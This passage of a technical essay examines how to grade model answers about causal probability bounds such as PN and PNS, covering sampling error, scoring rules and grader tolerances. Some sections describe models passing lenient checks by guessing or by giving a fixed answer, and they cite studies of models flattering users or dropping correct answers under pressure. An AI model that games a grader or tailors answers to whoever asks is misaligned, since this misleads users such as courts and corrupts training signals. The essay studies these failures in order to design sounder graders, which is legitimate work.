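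Cheng and colleagues found that the estimates clustered tightly around the exact bounds at a sample size of 1,921, and they suggest that 500 may be enough in practice. The evidence for 500 is weak. Their average error keeps the sign of each error, so overestimates cancel underestimates and the average can be close to zero even when individual estimates are poor. Their plots also still show wide scatter at 481.

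The delta method also applies to PN, but none of these numbers do. In the running example, a margin of 0.05 on PN's lower bound requires about 3,000 people in the untreated arm, even with exact records, while a trial of 1,921 people has only about 960 in that arm. The number needed for PN depends heavily on how common the treated-and-recovered group is, so no single sample size suits every question.

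### When the two studies describe different people

Sampling error shrinks as studies grow, but the error from combining two different populations does not. Suppose the trial had enrolled healthier patients than those in the records, and 55% of them recovered without treatment instead of 40%. The formulas would then put PN between 0 and 0.286. The correct interval for the patients in the records is 0.286 to 0.714. The two intervals share only an endpoint, so a grader would reject almost every answer it should accept.

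The compatibility inequalities would not reveal this mismatch, because they require only that the untreated recovery rate lie between 0.15 and 0.65, and it is 0.55. The width of that range equals the share of patients in the records who took the treatment, which is half here. The check on the untreated rate is therefore strict only when nearly everyone in the records went untreated.

A violation doesn't prove that the populations differ either. With the lawsuit's numbers, two studies of the same population would contradict each other almost half the time by chance. A grader's designer should therefore check whether a violation is larger than sampling error can explain. The lawsuit's 13 deaths are one below the limit, and the standard error is 3.7 deaths, so that violation is too small to show whether the populations differ.

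If researchers know the age and health of the people in both studies, they can reweight the trial's participants to match the patients in the records. This assumes that people of the same age and health respond alike in both studies. Researchers can also state how different the populations might be and widen the bounds accordingly. If the untreated rate could differ by 5 points between the two populations, each bound on PN should move outwards by 0.05 / 0.35 = 0.14, slightly more than the sampling margin with 500 people per arm.

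### Missing results

Manski's treatment of unseen outcomes also applies when patients drop out of a trial, as they often do. Suppose 10% of the untreated arm left before anyone recorded their outcome, and 40% of the rest recovered. The recovery rate for the whole untreated arm is then 36% if none of those who left recovered and 46% if all of them did. This widens the bounds on PN from 0.286 and 0.714 to 0.11 and 0.83. The original interval returns if we assume that those who left recovered at the same rate as those who stayed, but the data can't confirm that.

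A published report might state only that the drug raised recovery by 20 points, omitting the rate in each arm even though the data exist. Combined with the records, this still puts PNS between 0.2 and 0.5, as before. But PN could be anything from 0 to 1, because the untreated rate could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.65. A question about PN therefore has to include the recovery rate in the untreated arm.

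### Testing the software

Several programs compute bounds automatically. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, compares nine methods and packages them as Python software. For each scenario, Maringgele generated 2,000 artificial populations, drew 500 people from each, and counted how often each method's interval missed the true value. All the data were observational, so the thesis does not test bounds that combine trial data with observational records.

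Two of the nine methods treat the confidence interval around a regression estimate as bounds. One, two-stage least squares, tries to correct for confounding with an instrumental variable. The other, ordinary regression, gives an interval that allows for sampling error but not for confounding. Its 95% intervals missed the true average effect in 13% of the simulations with a yes-or-no outcome and in 73% of those with a continuous outcome, where the intervals were very narrow.

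The formulas did much better. Manski's no-assumption bounds missed the true average effect in one of 2,000 simulations, and Tian and Pearl's bounds for records alone never missed the true PNS. Containing the true value is a lenient test for Tian and Pearl's bounds, because with records alone the lower bound is always 0, and the interval was 0.52 wide on average. An interval can contain the true value even when both its ends are wrong.

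Two general-purpose programs, causaloptim and autobound, derive bounds from a causal diagram by optimisation. On the simplest data, both matched the formulas. When Maringgele added an instrumental variable, causaloptim's bounds missed the true PNS in 17% of the simulations where it returned an answer, and autobound's missed it in 2%. Each program returned no bounds in 4% to 5% of cases. Both are meant to compute sharp bounds, and a given dataset has only one pair of sharp bounds, so the gap must come from the software or from how each program handles samples that contradict its assumptions.

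Another method searches for populations that fit the data, starting from 30 random points, and reports the lowest and highest values it finds. Its intervals for the average effect averaged about 0.66 in width. As an earlier section explained, the correct width without further assumptions is always 1, so the search missed part of the correct interval.

The thesis also contains a result that cannot be right. One method adds to the linear programme the assumption that the hidden confounder carries little information. An extra constraint cannot widen an interval, yet in the main simulation with yes-or-no variables, this method's average interval for PNS was as wide as 0.72, against 0.52 for Tian and Pearl's formula. Maringgele writes that a stricter limit on that information narrows the intervals but makes them miss the true value more often. That does not explain intervals wider than the formula's,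 which probably come from an error in the code or the solver. Anyone who builds a grader can run the same check, because an added assumption that widens the bounds indicates an error.

### Networks for small groups

Computing bounds for a patient of a particular age, sex and medical history requires a trial and records for people who share those characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 such groups, and most are too small to use. Neural networks can learn the bounds in large groups and predict them for small ones.

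Wang and Li (2025), in *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models*, tried this on one artificial population with 32,768 groups. They generated 50 million trial participants and 50 million records, and about 2,000 groups had enough of both. After training on these groups, their best network predicted the PNS bounds with an average error of 0.022 for the lower bound and 0.025 for the upper. The other kinds of model they tried had average errors above 0.10 on the upper bound.

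In *Learning Probabilities of Causation with Mask-Augmented Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used four artificial populations and far less data, from 50,000 to 500,000 people in each study. They also trained on broader groups that leave some characteristics unspecified, which raises the number of possible training examples from 1,024 to 59,049. The average error was about 0.03, whereas applying the formulas directly to the small groups gave errors of roughly 0.15 to 0.21.

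For one simulated patient, the exact bounds on PNS were 0.223 and 0.275. When applied to the handful of similar patients, the formulas gave exactly 1, which would mean the drug was certain to save the patient. The network did far better, giving 0.199 to 0.289, but an average error of 0.03 is still large for an interval only 0.05 wide.

One weakness in Wang and colleagues' validation of the networks is how they chose the minimum group size for including a group's bounds in the training data. They tried minimums from 100 to 2,000 people and reported the one whose predictions came closest to the exact bounds. With real data, the exact bounds are generally unavailable for this check, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

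The evidence is also less varied than the number of papers suggests. One of the four artificial populations has the same randomly chosen coefficients as a population used in both sample-size papers. Copies of all four papers also omit a prime from the upper bound on PNS, as described earlier. If the code contains the same error, the networks learned the wrong bounds, and the test could not reveal this because its answers come from the same formula.

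### One model for every question

In *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, Bellot and Dhir (2026) train a single network to bound many causal quantities. They generate artificial populations from random causal diagrams and random shares for each response type. From each population they draw a set of records and compute the true answer to a causal question. The network learns to predict a probability distribution over possible answers from the records, and the lowest and highest answers with any probability serve as the bounds. For one treatment and one outcome, the random shares are the eight unknowns of the linear programme.

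The generated populations must include every possible population, since otherwise the network could learn to exclude values that are consistent with the data. Bellot and Dhir prove that their generated populations meet this requirement. They also prove that the bounds become exact as the number of records grows, if the network is large enough and fully trained.

Bellot and Dhir tested the network on systems with two yes-or-no variables, for which formulas give the exact bounds. The network's intervals covered their target in 99% to 100% of runs, and their average width fell from 0.70 with 10 records to 0.63 with 400. An existing sampling method reached the same width with 400 records but took 1.5 seconds per dataset, while the network took 0.025 seconds. Coverage and average width don't show how far each end of an interval was from its exact value. Bellot and Dhir could have used the formulas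 to report that distance.

A grader would have to use the full range of the network's distribution, because the central 95% leaves out values that the data allow, however many records there are. If the distribution were uniform between 0.286 and 0.714, for example, the central 95% would run from 0.296 to 0.704. Bellot and Dhir state that a 95% set from the network covers the whole identified interval in 95% of large samples. This claim seems to be true only of a set designed to cover the interval, not of one that contains 95% of the probability for the answer itself. The network also accepts only observational records at present, so it could not use the trial in the running example.

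## How can a grader turn bounds into a score?

A grader that has computed the bounds still needs a rule for turning an answer into a score. Suppose for now that the figures in the running example are exact, so PN lies between 0.286 and 0.714. A designer could choose among four rules, which require different things of the model.

| Score | What the model gives | Best answer in the running example |
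|---|---|---|
| Membership | One value for PN | Any value from 0.286 to 0.714 |
| Endpoint | A lower and an upper bound | 0.286 and 0.714 |
| Verdict | Whether the data establish, rule out or leave open that PN exceeds 0.5 | "Leave open" |
| Width-penalised | An interval | 0.286 to 0.714 |

### Membership and endpoints

The membership score is 1 if the stated value lies inside the bounds and 0 otherwise. It checks whether the answer is consistent with the trial and the records, so in the running example it rejects 0.9 and accepts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 alike. The next section covers how a model could exploit this. A value picked at random between 0 and 1 would pass 43% of the time there. How strict the check is depends on the data. With the records alone, PN can be anything from 0 to 1, so every answer passes. In the drug lawsuit the bounds meet at 1, so the score becomes an ordinary check against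 a single right answer.

The endpoint score grades the bounds that the model states. In the simplest version, the model earns 1 if both bounds are correct to within a small tolerance, and 0 otherwise. This checks the model's calculation, because typical mistakes lead to different numbers. A model that ignores the records and assumes no confounding gets a lower bound of 0.333 instead of 0.286. For PNS, the lost prime would change the upper bound.

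Partial credit for near misses can reward poor answers. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the average error of the two bounds. An answer of "0 to 1", which takes no work, then earns 0.71. An answer of 0.5 for both bounds earns 0.79, although the data don't determine an exact probability. It would be safer for credit to fall to zero once the average error reaches about 0.05.

### A verdict on a threshold

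A court only needs to know whether PN exceeds 0.5. The data establish that it does if the lower bound is above 0.5, rule it out if the upper bound is 0.5 or less, and leave the question open otherwise. The right verdict is "leave open" in the running example and "establish" in the lawsuit.

The verdict score depends only on where the model places the interval relative to the threshold. A model that wrongly calculates the interval as 0.333 to 1 also answers "leave open" and earns full marks. A model that guesses among the three verdicts earns full marks one time in three. If most questions in a test have the same verdict, a model can do well by always giving that verdict, so the designer should balance the three verdicts across the test.

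Asking about several thresholds makes the score stricter. In the running example, given the data, PN must exceed 0.2, may or may not exceed 0.3 or 0.7, and cannot exceed 0.8. These four verdicts place the lower bound between 0.2 and 0.3 and the upper bound between 0.7 and 0.8. With enough thresholds, the verdict score becomes an endpoint score.

### Paying for an interval

The last design lets the model report any interval and rewards intervals that contain the whole identified set. Containment alone is useless as a reward because the interval from 0 to 1 contains every possible identified set, so a model could always report it and earn full marks without using the data.

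A charge for width fixes this. Let L and U be the true bounds, let a and b be the reported ones, and let r be the penalty rate:

score = (1 if a ≤ L and b ≥ U, otherwise 0) − r × (b − a)

A model that knows L and U gets its best score by reporting exactly those bounds whenever r(U − L) is less than 1. An interval that contains the identified set is at least U − L wide, so it scores at most 1 − r(U − L), and only the exact bounds score that much. An interval that does not contain the identified set scores at most 0, which the model can get by reporting a single point. No identified set is wider than 1, so any rate above 0 and below 1 makes the exact bounds the best report for every question.

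Here is how several reports on the running example score at a rate of 0.5:

| Reported interval | Contains the identified set? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.286 to 0.714 | Yes | 0.79 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | 0.70 |
| 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 0.5 to 0.5 | No | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | No | −0.20 |

In this example any rate below 2.33 would work, but a rate above 1 fails on other questions. With the records alone, for example, the identified set runs from 0 to 1. At a rate of 1.5, the correct answer would score −0.5 and an invented point value would score 0, so the grader would reward the model for making up a number when the data don't narrow the range at all.

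The derivation assumes that the model assigns probability 1 to the correct bounds. Suppose instead that it is certain only of the upper bound, 0.714, and assigns 80% probability to a lower bound of 0.286 and 20% to a lower bound of 0. Its expected score is 0.8 − 0.43r if it reports 0.286 to 0.714, and 1 − 0.71r if it reports 0 to 0.714. The wider interval has the higher expected score at any rate r below 0.7. At a rate of 0.5, the model should therefore report the wider interval, even though it assigns 0.286 four times the probability of 0. Under the all-or-nothing endpoint score, it should report 0.286 as the lower bound.

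Which behaviour is preferable depends on what the answers are for. A needlessly wide interval gives a court less information than it could have had, while one that is too narrow excludes possibilities the data allow. A designer who thinks the second mistake is worse has a reason to choose the width-penalised score with a low rate.

### Scores that wait for an outcome

Statisticians use proper scoring rules to reward honest probabilities. The best known is the Brier score. A forecaster states a probability q that it will rain, and receives a penalty of (q − 1)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.6 and 0.28 for saying 0.8. In general, if the forecaster believes the chance is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. A rule is strictly proper if the honest report is always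 the single best one.

These rules are attractive for training because they don't require knowing the true probability. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, notes that a strictly proper rule needs only the reported probabilities and the eventual outcome. The true value of PN is also unknown, so a proper scoring rule may seem to solve the grader's problem.

A scoring rule can't directly grade a reported probability of necessity (PN), because it would need to know whether a treated patient who recovered would also have recovered without the drug, which no one can observe. Scoring forecasts of observable outcomes, such as recovery among the next patients in the trial, doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster who believes in the no-harm population and one who believes in the mixed population would make the same forecasts, so they would get identical scores while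 reporting PNs of 0.29 and 0.57.

A grader could also make up an outcome by simulating populations that match the data, picking a treated patient who recovered, and looking up that patient's response type. The model's best answer is then the average PN across the simulated populations. That average is 0.57 if the grader simulates only the mixed population and 0.5 if it spreads its populations evenly across the interval. The data in the question are the same in both cases, so the model learns which populations the designer chose.

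The Winkler interval score looks closer to what the grader needs because it applies to intervals, but it requires a realised value. For a 95% interval, the penalty is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the realised value falls outside it. The width-penalised score is similar, but it compares the report with a set that the grader can compute. Simulated populations would supply a realised value for Winkler's score, since each has a known PN. Even then, the best report would be the middle 95% of the simulated values, which leaves out some values that the data allow, as it did with Bellot and Dhir's network.

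### Beliefs that are sets

The model may reasonably believe only that PN is between 0.286 and 0.714, with no view about where. Philosophers and statisticians call such a belief an imprecise probability. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no strictly proper scoring rule can reward people for reporting one honestly.

No scoring rule can be strictly proper for both exact forecasts and ranges. Suppose one forecaster is sure that the chance of rain is exactly 0.6, and another believes only that it is between 0.5 and 0.7. A strictly proper rule must make the first forecaster expect a better score from "0.6" than from "0.5 to 0.7". It must also make the second expect at least as good a score from "0.5 to 0.7" as from "0.6", whichever chance in that range is the right one, including 0.6. These two requirements contradict each other when the chance is 0.6.

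Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, add that dropping the word "strictly" doesn't help much, because a rule that merely never penalizes honesty must give every forecast the same score. We can see why by comparing the honest point forecast with the report "0 to 1". By the argument above, the two must get the same average score whatever the chance of rain, p. The report "0 to 1" gets one fixed score if it rains and another if it doesn't, so its average score is a straight line in p. The average Brier penalty for honest point forecasts is p(1 − p), a curve that rises to 0.25 in the middle and returns to zero, so no straight line can match it. Only rules that ignore the forecast give honest point forecasts a straight-line average.

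The philosopher Jim Joyce holds both that rational beliefs are those that come close to the truth and that beliefs may be sets of probabilities. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the result to argue that these views are incompatible. According to Singh and colleagues, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also warned that attempts to get around the theorem can reward false precision.

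Schervish, Seidenfeld and others have since taken a different route, which is to keep an ordinary strictly proper rule and ask which single forecasts a person with a set of probabilities would find acceptable. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, show that the answer depends on how the person decides:

- Someone who accepts any forecast that is best under at least one probability in their set will accept exactly the values in the set.
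- Someone who rejects a forecast only when one rival beats it under every probability in the set will accept the same values, with any gaps between them filled in.
- Someone who guards against the worst case will give a single number. Under the Brier score it is 0.5 if their set spans 0.5, and otherwise the end of the set nearest to 0.5.

The worst-case forecaster matters for anyone who trains a model with such a rule. If the forecaster's set is 0.286 to 0.714, the Brier score leads the forecaster to answer 0.5, which looks like an estimate but only reflects caution. Schervish and colleagues give another strictly proper rule under which the cautious answer from the same data would be 0.577, which is above the 0.5 threshold that a court would care about.

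### Drawing the rule at random

Singh and colleagues did find a way to reward forecasters for honestly reporting a set of probabilities, by involving the person who will use the forecast. This decision maker chooses an action based on the report and pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the action's eventual value. To act on a set of probabilities, the decision maker needs a rule for combining them, such as averaging them or planning for the worst case.

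If the forecaster knows the rule in advance, they neither lose nor gain by reporting honestly. A decision maker who always averages the two ends will treat "0.5 to 0.7" and "0.6" alike, so the forecaster may as well say "0.6". Singh and colleagues propose drawing the weights on the two ends at random after the forecaster has reported, so that the forecaster knows only how likely each weighting is.

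Suppose the payment works like the Brier score and every weighting is equally likely. If the forecaster misstates the lower end by d and the upper end by e, the average cost is

(d² + de + e²) / 3,

which is zero only when both ends are honest. Someone who believes 0.5 to 0.7 and says "0.6" loses 0.0033 on average. That is a third of what it costs to misstate a single probability by 0.1, so the incentive is real but weak.

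The method works under several conditions. Each probability needs its own best action, since a decision maker who only chooses whether to carry an umbrella would treat 0.7 and 0.8 alike. Every weighting must have some chance of being drawn. The forecaster also has to apply the weights to their own beliefs when working out what to expect, which is demanding for someone who claims to have no weights. Finally, the decision maker's payoff still depends on what happens. That is fine for rain, but PN has no observable outcome, so the method can't be used. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for later work.

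### Checking a calculation

The impossibility theorem does not apply to the endpoint score. The theorem concerns a grader who sees only a report and an outcome, and wants to reward reports that match the forecaster's private belief. The endpoint grader compares the report with two numbers it has computed itself, so the model's belief about PN doesn't matter. The same reasoning applies to the verdict and width-penalised scores.

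This also means that the endpoint score doesn't measure whether a model's own opinion about the drug is honest or sensible. Suppose a model has good medical reasons to think the drug never harms anyone, and so believes that PN is 0.286. It still gets the best score by answering 0.286 to 0.714, because the question is about what the data allow.

A model can be unsure about its arithmetic, though, and a proper scoring rule can reward it for reporting that uncertainty, because the grader can check whether the stated bounds are correct. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that would suit this, developed earlier for questions with one right answer. The model gives an answer and a confidence, and gets 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, minus the Brier penalty on its confidence. A model that is 80% confident in its bounds would get 0.96 if they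 are right and −0.64 if they are wrong. The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence, but that confidence is about the calculation, not about where in the interval PN lies.

### How much tolerance?

Even with exact figures, a grader has to allow for rounding. A model that answers 0.29 to 0.71 has correctly rounded the interval 0.286 to 0.714, but its answer is slightly too narrow to contain that interval, so its containment score would be zero. A tolerance of 0.01 on each end solves this.

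The tolerance also has to allow for rounding in the question. If "40% recovered" could mean anything from 39.5% to 40.5%, each bound on PN could be off by 0.005 / 0.35 = 0.014, which is more than 0.01. In the lawsuit, a rounding error of 0.05 percentage points in a death rate would move the lower bound by 0.5. The simplest fix is to tell the model to treat the printed figures as exact.

The tolerance should also be small enough to reject likely mistakes. The lower bound on PN is 0.286, but a model that uses only the trial data gets 0.333, so any tolerance above 0.048 would accept that wrong answer. Designers can choose figures that keep such mistakes well apart from the right answer, and they should vary the data so that different expressions in the formulas determine the bounds.

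Sampling error is a larger problem. When Tian and Pearl conclude that the drug killed Mr. A with 100% assurance, they add "barring sample errors", and the last section showed how much their conclusion depends on that condition. If the grader treats its bounds as facts about patients, it should widen them. With 500 people in each arm and the records treated as exact, it would accept any PN from 0.18 to 0.82. It would accept the verdict "establish" only if the estimated lower bound were above about 0.60 instead of 0.50.

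When expressions for a bound are tied, a grader needs more tolerance than the usual margin provides. For the drug that does nothing, with the same sample sizes as in the last section, the estimated lower bound on PNS is above 0.06 in about 5% of samples, so a grader with a tolerance of 0.06 would reject the true answer, 0, that often. With the usual one-sided margin for the difference between two trial arms, 0.052, the grader would reject it about 9% of the time.

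Tolerances this wide would defeat the purpose of the endpoint score. With a tolerance of 0.12 either way, the margin on PN with 500 people per arm, a grader would accept lower bounds from 0.17 to 0.41, including most of the answers that wrong methods produce. It seems better to treat sampling error separately and ask for the interval that the printed figures imply, with a tolerance for rounding only. A designer who wants the model to account for sampling error can ask for the wider interval, 0.18 to 0.82, provided the question states the sample sizes and the method.

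### Answers that add an assumption

A knowledgeable model might correctly reply, "If the drug never harms anyone, PN is 0.286." The membership score would accept this answer, but it would also accept "0.286" with no explanation, or the false answer "0.5, if the drug never harms anyone". Grading such answers properly takes three checks.

First, the assumption has to come from a list that the grader can handle. Otherwise, the model could write "assuming that PN is 0.6, PN is 0.6" and be right every time.

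Next, the data must not contradict the assumption. For monotonicity, the grader can use the earlier test, which compares the recovery rate in the records with the trial's two rates. Tian and Pearl state that no stricter test is possible with these data, because any figures that pass fit some population in which the treatment harms no one. Li and Pearl's vaccine example fails the test, and the formula that assumes no harm gives a PNS of 0.05 there, far below the interval that the trial and the records allow.

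Finally, the stated value has to follow from the assumption. The table shows the checks applied to five answers about PN in the running example, where the model has both the trial and the records.

| Assumption stated | PN stated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The drug never harms | 0.286 | Correct |
| The drug never harms | 0.333 | Wrong: the value doesn't follow |
| No confounding, and the drug never harms | 0.571 | Wrong: the data show confounding |
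| Among takers, recovery with the drug is independent of recovery without it | 0.5 | Correct |
| None | 0.5 | Wrong: the data don't fix a value |

Two correct answers in the table differ by more than 0.2, and the data are compatible with both, which is a reason not to give conditional answers the same reward as the bounds. If the rewards were equal, the model could pick whichever assumption made the arithmetic easiest, usually monotonicity, which reduces PNS to a subtraction. It would be better to reward the bounds first and give extra credit for a correct conditional value, so that the full answer would be "between 0.286 and 0.714, and 0.286 if the drug never harms anyone". If the question states the assumption, there is one right answer and an exact check is enough.

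Free-text answers are harder to grade because a program can match a choice from a menu but can't reliably tell whether "the drug is safe" means that it never prevents a recovery. A grader that uses another language model to interpret such phrases no longer relies on calculation alone.

### Training on such scores

Published training runs have used related rewards. Lu and colleagues rewarded exact answers to causal questions about artificial worlds, and *AlphaBet* uses outcomes that eventually become known. Puri and colleagues came closer to rewarding bounds. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to give a set of answers and rewarded it for each correct one. None of the three rewarded a model for identified bounds, so they offer no direct evidence of how a model would respond to the scores described here.

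The run by Puri and colleagues still gives some idea of what to expect. In their medical task, the model reads a patient's symptoms and lists three possible diagnoses, and the grader has the full set of conditions that are plausible given those symptoms. This set is similar to an identified set, except that its members are diseases instead of numbers. The reward doesn't penalize wrong diagnoses, so only the limit of three stops the model from listing every disease. The limit therefore serves the same purpose as a width penalty. The score for correct diagnoses was 0.79, compared with 0.62 for a model trained to give one answer and sampled three times.

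The accuracy of a single diagnosis fell from 0.50 to 0.42, counting only the first diagnosis from the model that lists three. Training a model to describe everything the evidence allows may make it worse at naming the most likely possibility, although in the paper's coding task the accuracy of the first answer rose from 0.29 to 0.49. A similar loss would be harder to detect with PN, because nobody could check which value inside the interval was right.

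## What does an answer inside the bounds leave unconstrained?

In the running example, the membership score accepts any stated PN from 0.286 to 0.714. The value a model states within that interval could depend on luck, a tendency to agree with the user, an opinion absorbed in training, or a mistake that happens to land in the right range. A designer can measure how much room each of these has to affect the answer, and can usually reduce it.

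### Guessing

A random guess passes 43% of the time in the running example. If a model makes eight such guesses at the question during training, there is a 99% chance that at least one passes, and training would then reinforce an answer that carries no information about the drug.

A model can pass many questions by giving the same answer every time, even when the questions vary. Suppose a designer draws the takers' recovery rate with the drug, q, and their rate without it, r, evenly between 0 and 1. The bounds on PN contain an answer v when r lies between q(1 − v) and 1 − qv. That range has length 1 − q whatever v is, so a model that always answers 0.5, or always answers 0.1, passes half of the questions on average. The pass rate for a fixed answer falls to 10% if the designer uses only questions where 90% of the takers recover with the drug.

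A penalty of w / (1 − w) for each answer outside an interval of width w gives a random guess an average score of zero. In the running example the penalty is 0.75, but an answer of 0.5 still earns full marks. The endpoint score is the stronger remedy, because two random numbers would match both bounds to within 0.01 less than once in a thousand attempts.

Programming gives some idea of how often a lenient check rewards wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that 8.82% of the programs rewarded in training had passed the usual tests but failed a stricter set. An audit judged about half of these (36% to 60%, allowing for sampling error) to be wrong, while the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the stricter tests. Programmers can write stricter tests to catch such errors, but nobody can write a test that finds the true PN inside the interval.

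### Telling each side what it wants to hear

Suppose the outcome in the running example is an injury, and the injured person's lawyer asks a model how probable it is that the treatment caused it. The model answers 0.71. The manufacturer's lawyer asks the same question and gets 0.29. Both answers fall inside the bounds and pass, but under the "more probable than not" standard, each favours the client of the lawyer who asked.

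The membership score cannot discourage this because it is the same for every answer inside the interval. Any other reward, however small, then determines which of those answers earns the most. If users' approval adds 0.01 points for each 0.1 that the model adds to PN, the answer that earns the most is 0.714. If approval rises as PN falls, it is 0.286.

Language models adjust their answers to the person asking. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that seven models were more agreeable or more non-committal when replying to people than when independently judging the same people's actions and opinions. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models on legal consultations, found that they could accept a client's account without checking it and then build legal support for it. The benchmark detects this by comparing the advice with the court record.

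Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, gave five models 304 short cases and asked whether the causal reasoning in each was sound. Most models held firm when the user argued for the flawed reasoning. They did worse when the user said they suspected the answer was wrong and asked the model to think again. Under that pressure, GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7% of its correct answers and Claude 3.5 Haiku abandoned 75.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 96.7% correct to 27.3%. Chang tested these models in January 2026 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. Abandoning a correct answer lowers a model's score in Chang's test because each case has one right label. Under the membership score, a model could move from 0.3 to 0.7 in response to the same pressure without changing its score, as long as both values lie inside the bounds.

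*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses 1,591 pairs of posts about personal disputes, with one post for each party, to measure how often a model tells both parties that they were not at fault. A grader could adapt this test to PN by asking the question once on behalf of each side and requiring the two numbers to match. This would catch inconsistency but not a constant bias, since a model that always answered 0.71 would pass. Asking for both bounds works better, since each side should then get "0.286 to 0.714". Even so, the model could stress the upper figure to one side and the lower figure to the other, and checking the numbers would not detect this.

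### Answers that contradict each other

A model might state that PN is 0.3, PS is 0.3 and PNS is 0.45. Each value lies inside its own interval, so three separate membership checks would pass all of them. But the identity that connects them gives

PNS = 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.21.

The model has claimed that the drug helps 45% of patients, and also that the helped patients add up to 21%.

Such contradictions are normal when each answer is checked separately. Once a model has stated PN and PS, only one value of PNS is consistent with them. If it picked all three at random from their intervals, its PNS would be within 0.01 of the consistent value only about 7% of the time. In the trial, the share of patients the drug helps minus the share it harms must also be 0.2. A claim that it helps 45% and harms 10% breaks this rule, although the data allow any harmed share from 0 to 0.3.

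The grader can check the model's answers exactly by adding the stated values to Tian and Pearl's linear programme as extra equations, with a small allowance for rounding, and looking for a solution. If none exists, no population fits both the data and the answers. The check also works on answers from separate conversations, provided they concern the same data.

Another way is to ask the model for the eight shares of a whole population instead of three probabilities. The grader checks that the shares reproduce the trial and the records, then calculates PN, PS and PNS from them, so the three values cannot contradict each other.

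Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, extend this idea to any causal diagram whose observed variables have finitely many values. They prove that hidden factors with finitely many states can reproduce every counterfactual probability the diagram allows, however complicated the real hidden factors are. A complete answer can therefore always be a finite list, though possibly a very long one. For a chain of three yes-or-no variables in which one hidden factor affects all three and another affects the last two, their formula gives each factor 32 states. If the variables have ten values each, as in one of their experiments, it gives each factor 10²¹ states. No model could write out such a list, and Zhang and colleagues use random sampling instead.

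Joint checks remove contradictory answers but not the choice between consistent ones. The no-harm population and the mixed population both pass.

### Priors that more data never correct

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to every possible population, and updates it with data. The prior matters less and less as patients accumulate for a quantity that the data determine, such as the recovery rate in the trial, but for PN it still matters however many patients there are. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) shows that, in the limit, the data locate the region of possible values and the prior determines how probability spreads within it.

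We can see the effect in the running example with a Dirichlet prior, the standard choice for shares that add up to 1. It gives each of the eight groups a weight, and a lower weight means the analyst expects the group to be smaller. The next table assumes unlimited data from both the trial and the records.

| Prior expectation | Average PN after unlimited data |
|---|---|
| All eight groups have equal weight | 0.50 |
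| The drug harms about 3% of patients | 0.32 |
| About 3% of patients never recover | 0.68 |

All three analysts reasoned correctly from the same data, and none will ever have to change their mind. Under the "more probable than not" standard, the last two would reach opposite verdicts.

Bayesian intervals have the same weakness. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) showed that in large samples the set of most probable values leaves out part of the identified set, whereas ordinary confidence sets extend beyond it. For the analyst who expects the drug to harm few patients, the 95% set runs from 0.286 to 0.542, which excludes the true PN of 0.57 if the mixed population is the real one.

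It can be reasonable to let the prior decide, because it may contain real knowledge. A doctor who knows that similar drugs rarely harm anyone has a good reason to favour the lower half of the interval. A language model asked for a single number may be drawing on something similar from the medical texts in its training data. But the grader sees only the number and can't tell from the trial and records whether knowledge or habit produced it.

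Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the full range of values their analysis allows, which they call the 100% credible interval. They prove that it converges to the sharp bounds as the data grow, provided the prior gives every value some chance. In one test with 1,000 records generated from an artificial population, the interval for PNS ran from 0 to 0.6775, which matches Tian and Pearl's formula for records alone. The true PNS was 0.1867, so the midpoint of the interval would have been off by 0.15.

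Another solution is to put the prior only on what the data can determine. In the running example, that means the figures from the trial and the records, and each possible set of figures implies its own pair of bounds. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) takes this approach and needs no prior for the quantity inside the bounds. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives general conditions under which such an analysis converges to the correct identified set as data accumulate. An analyst who follows either method reports an interval, so the endpoint score applies.

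### When several models agree

Without outside information, a designer can't find the right value by asking several language models and trusting the majority. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows why. It examines what can be learned about the true share of "yes" items when models label each item "yes" or "no" and nobody knows the right labels.

Without further assumptions, the labels don't narrow the possible share of true "yes" items. The models may label true "yes" items and true "no" items "yes" equally often, in which case any share from 0 to 1 would produce the same labels. Asking more models or repeating the question doesn't help. Assuming that the models label true "yes" items "yes" at least as often as true "no" items doesn't help either, because the rates could still be equal.

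Bounds become possible once researchers measure how accurate a model is on items with known labels. Suppose it says "yes" to at least a share a of the true "yes" items and "no" to at least a share b of the true "no" items. If it says "yes" to a share m of all items, the true share lies between

(m + b − 1) / b and m / a,

or between 0 and 1 where these limits fall outside that range.

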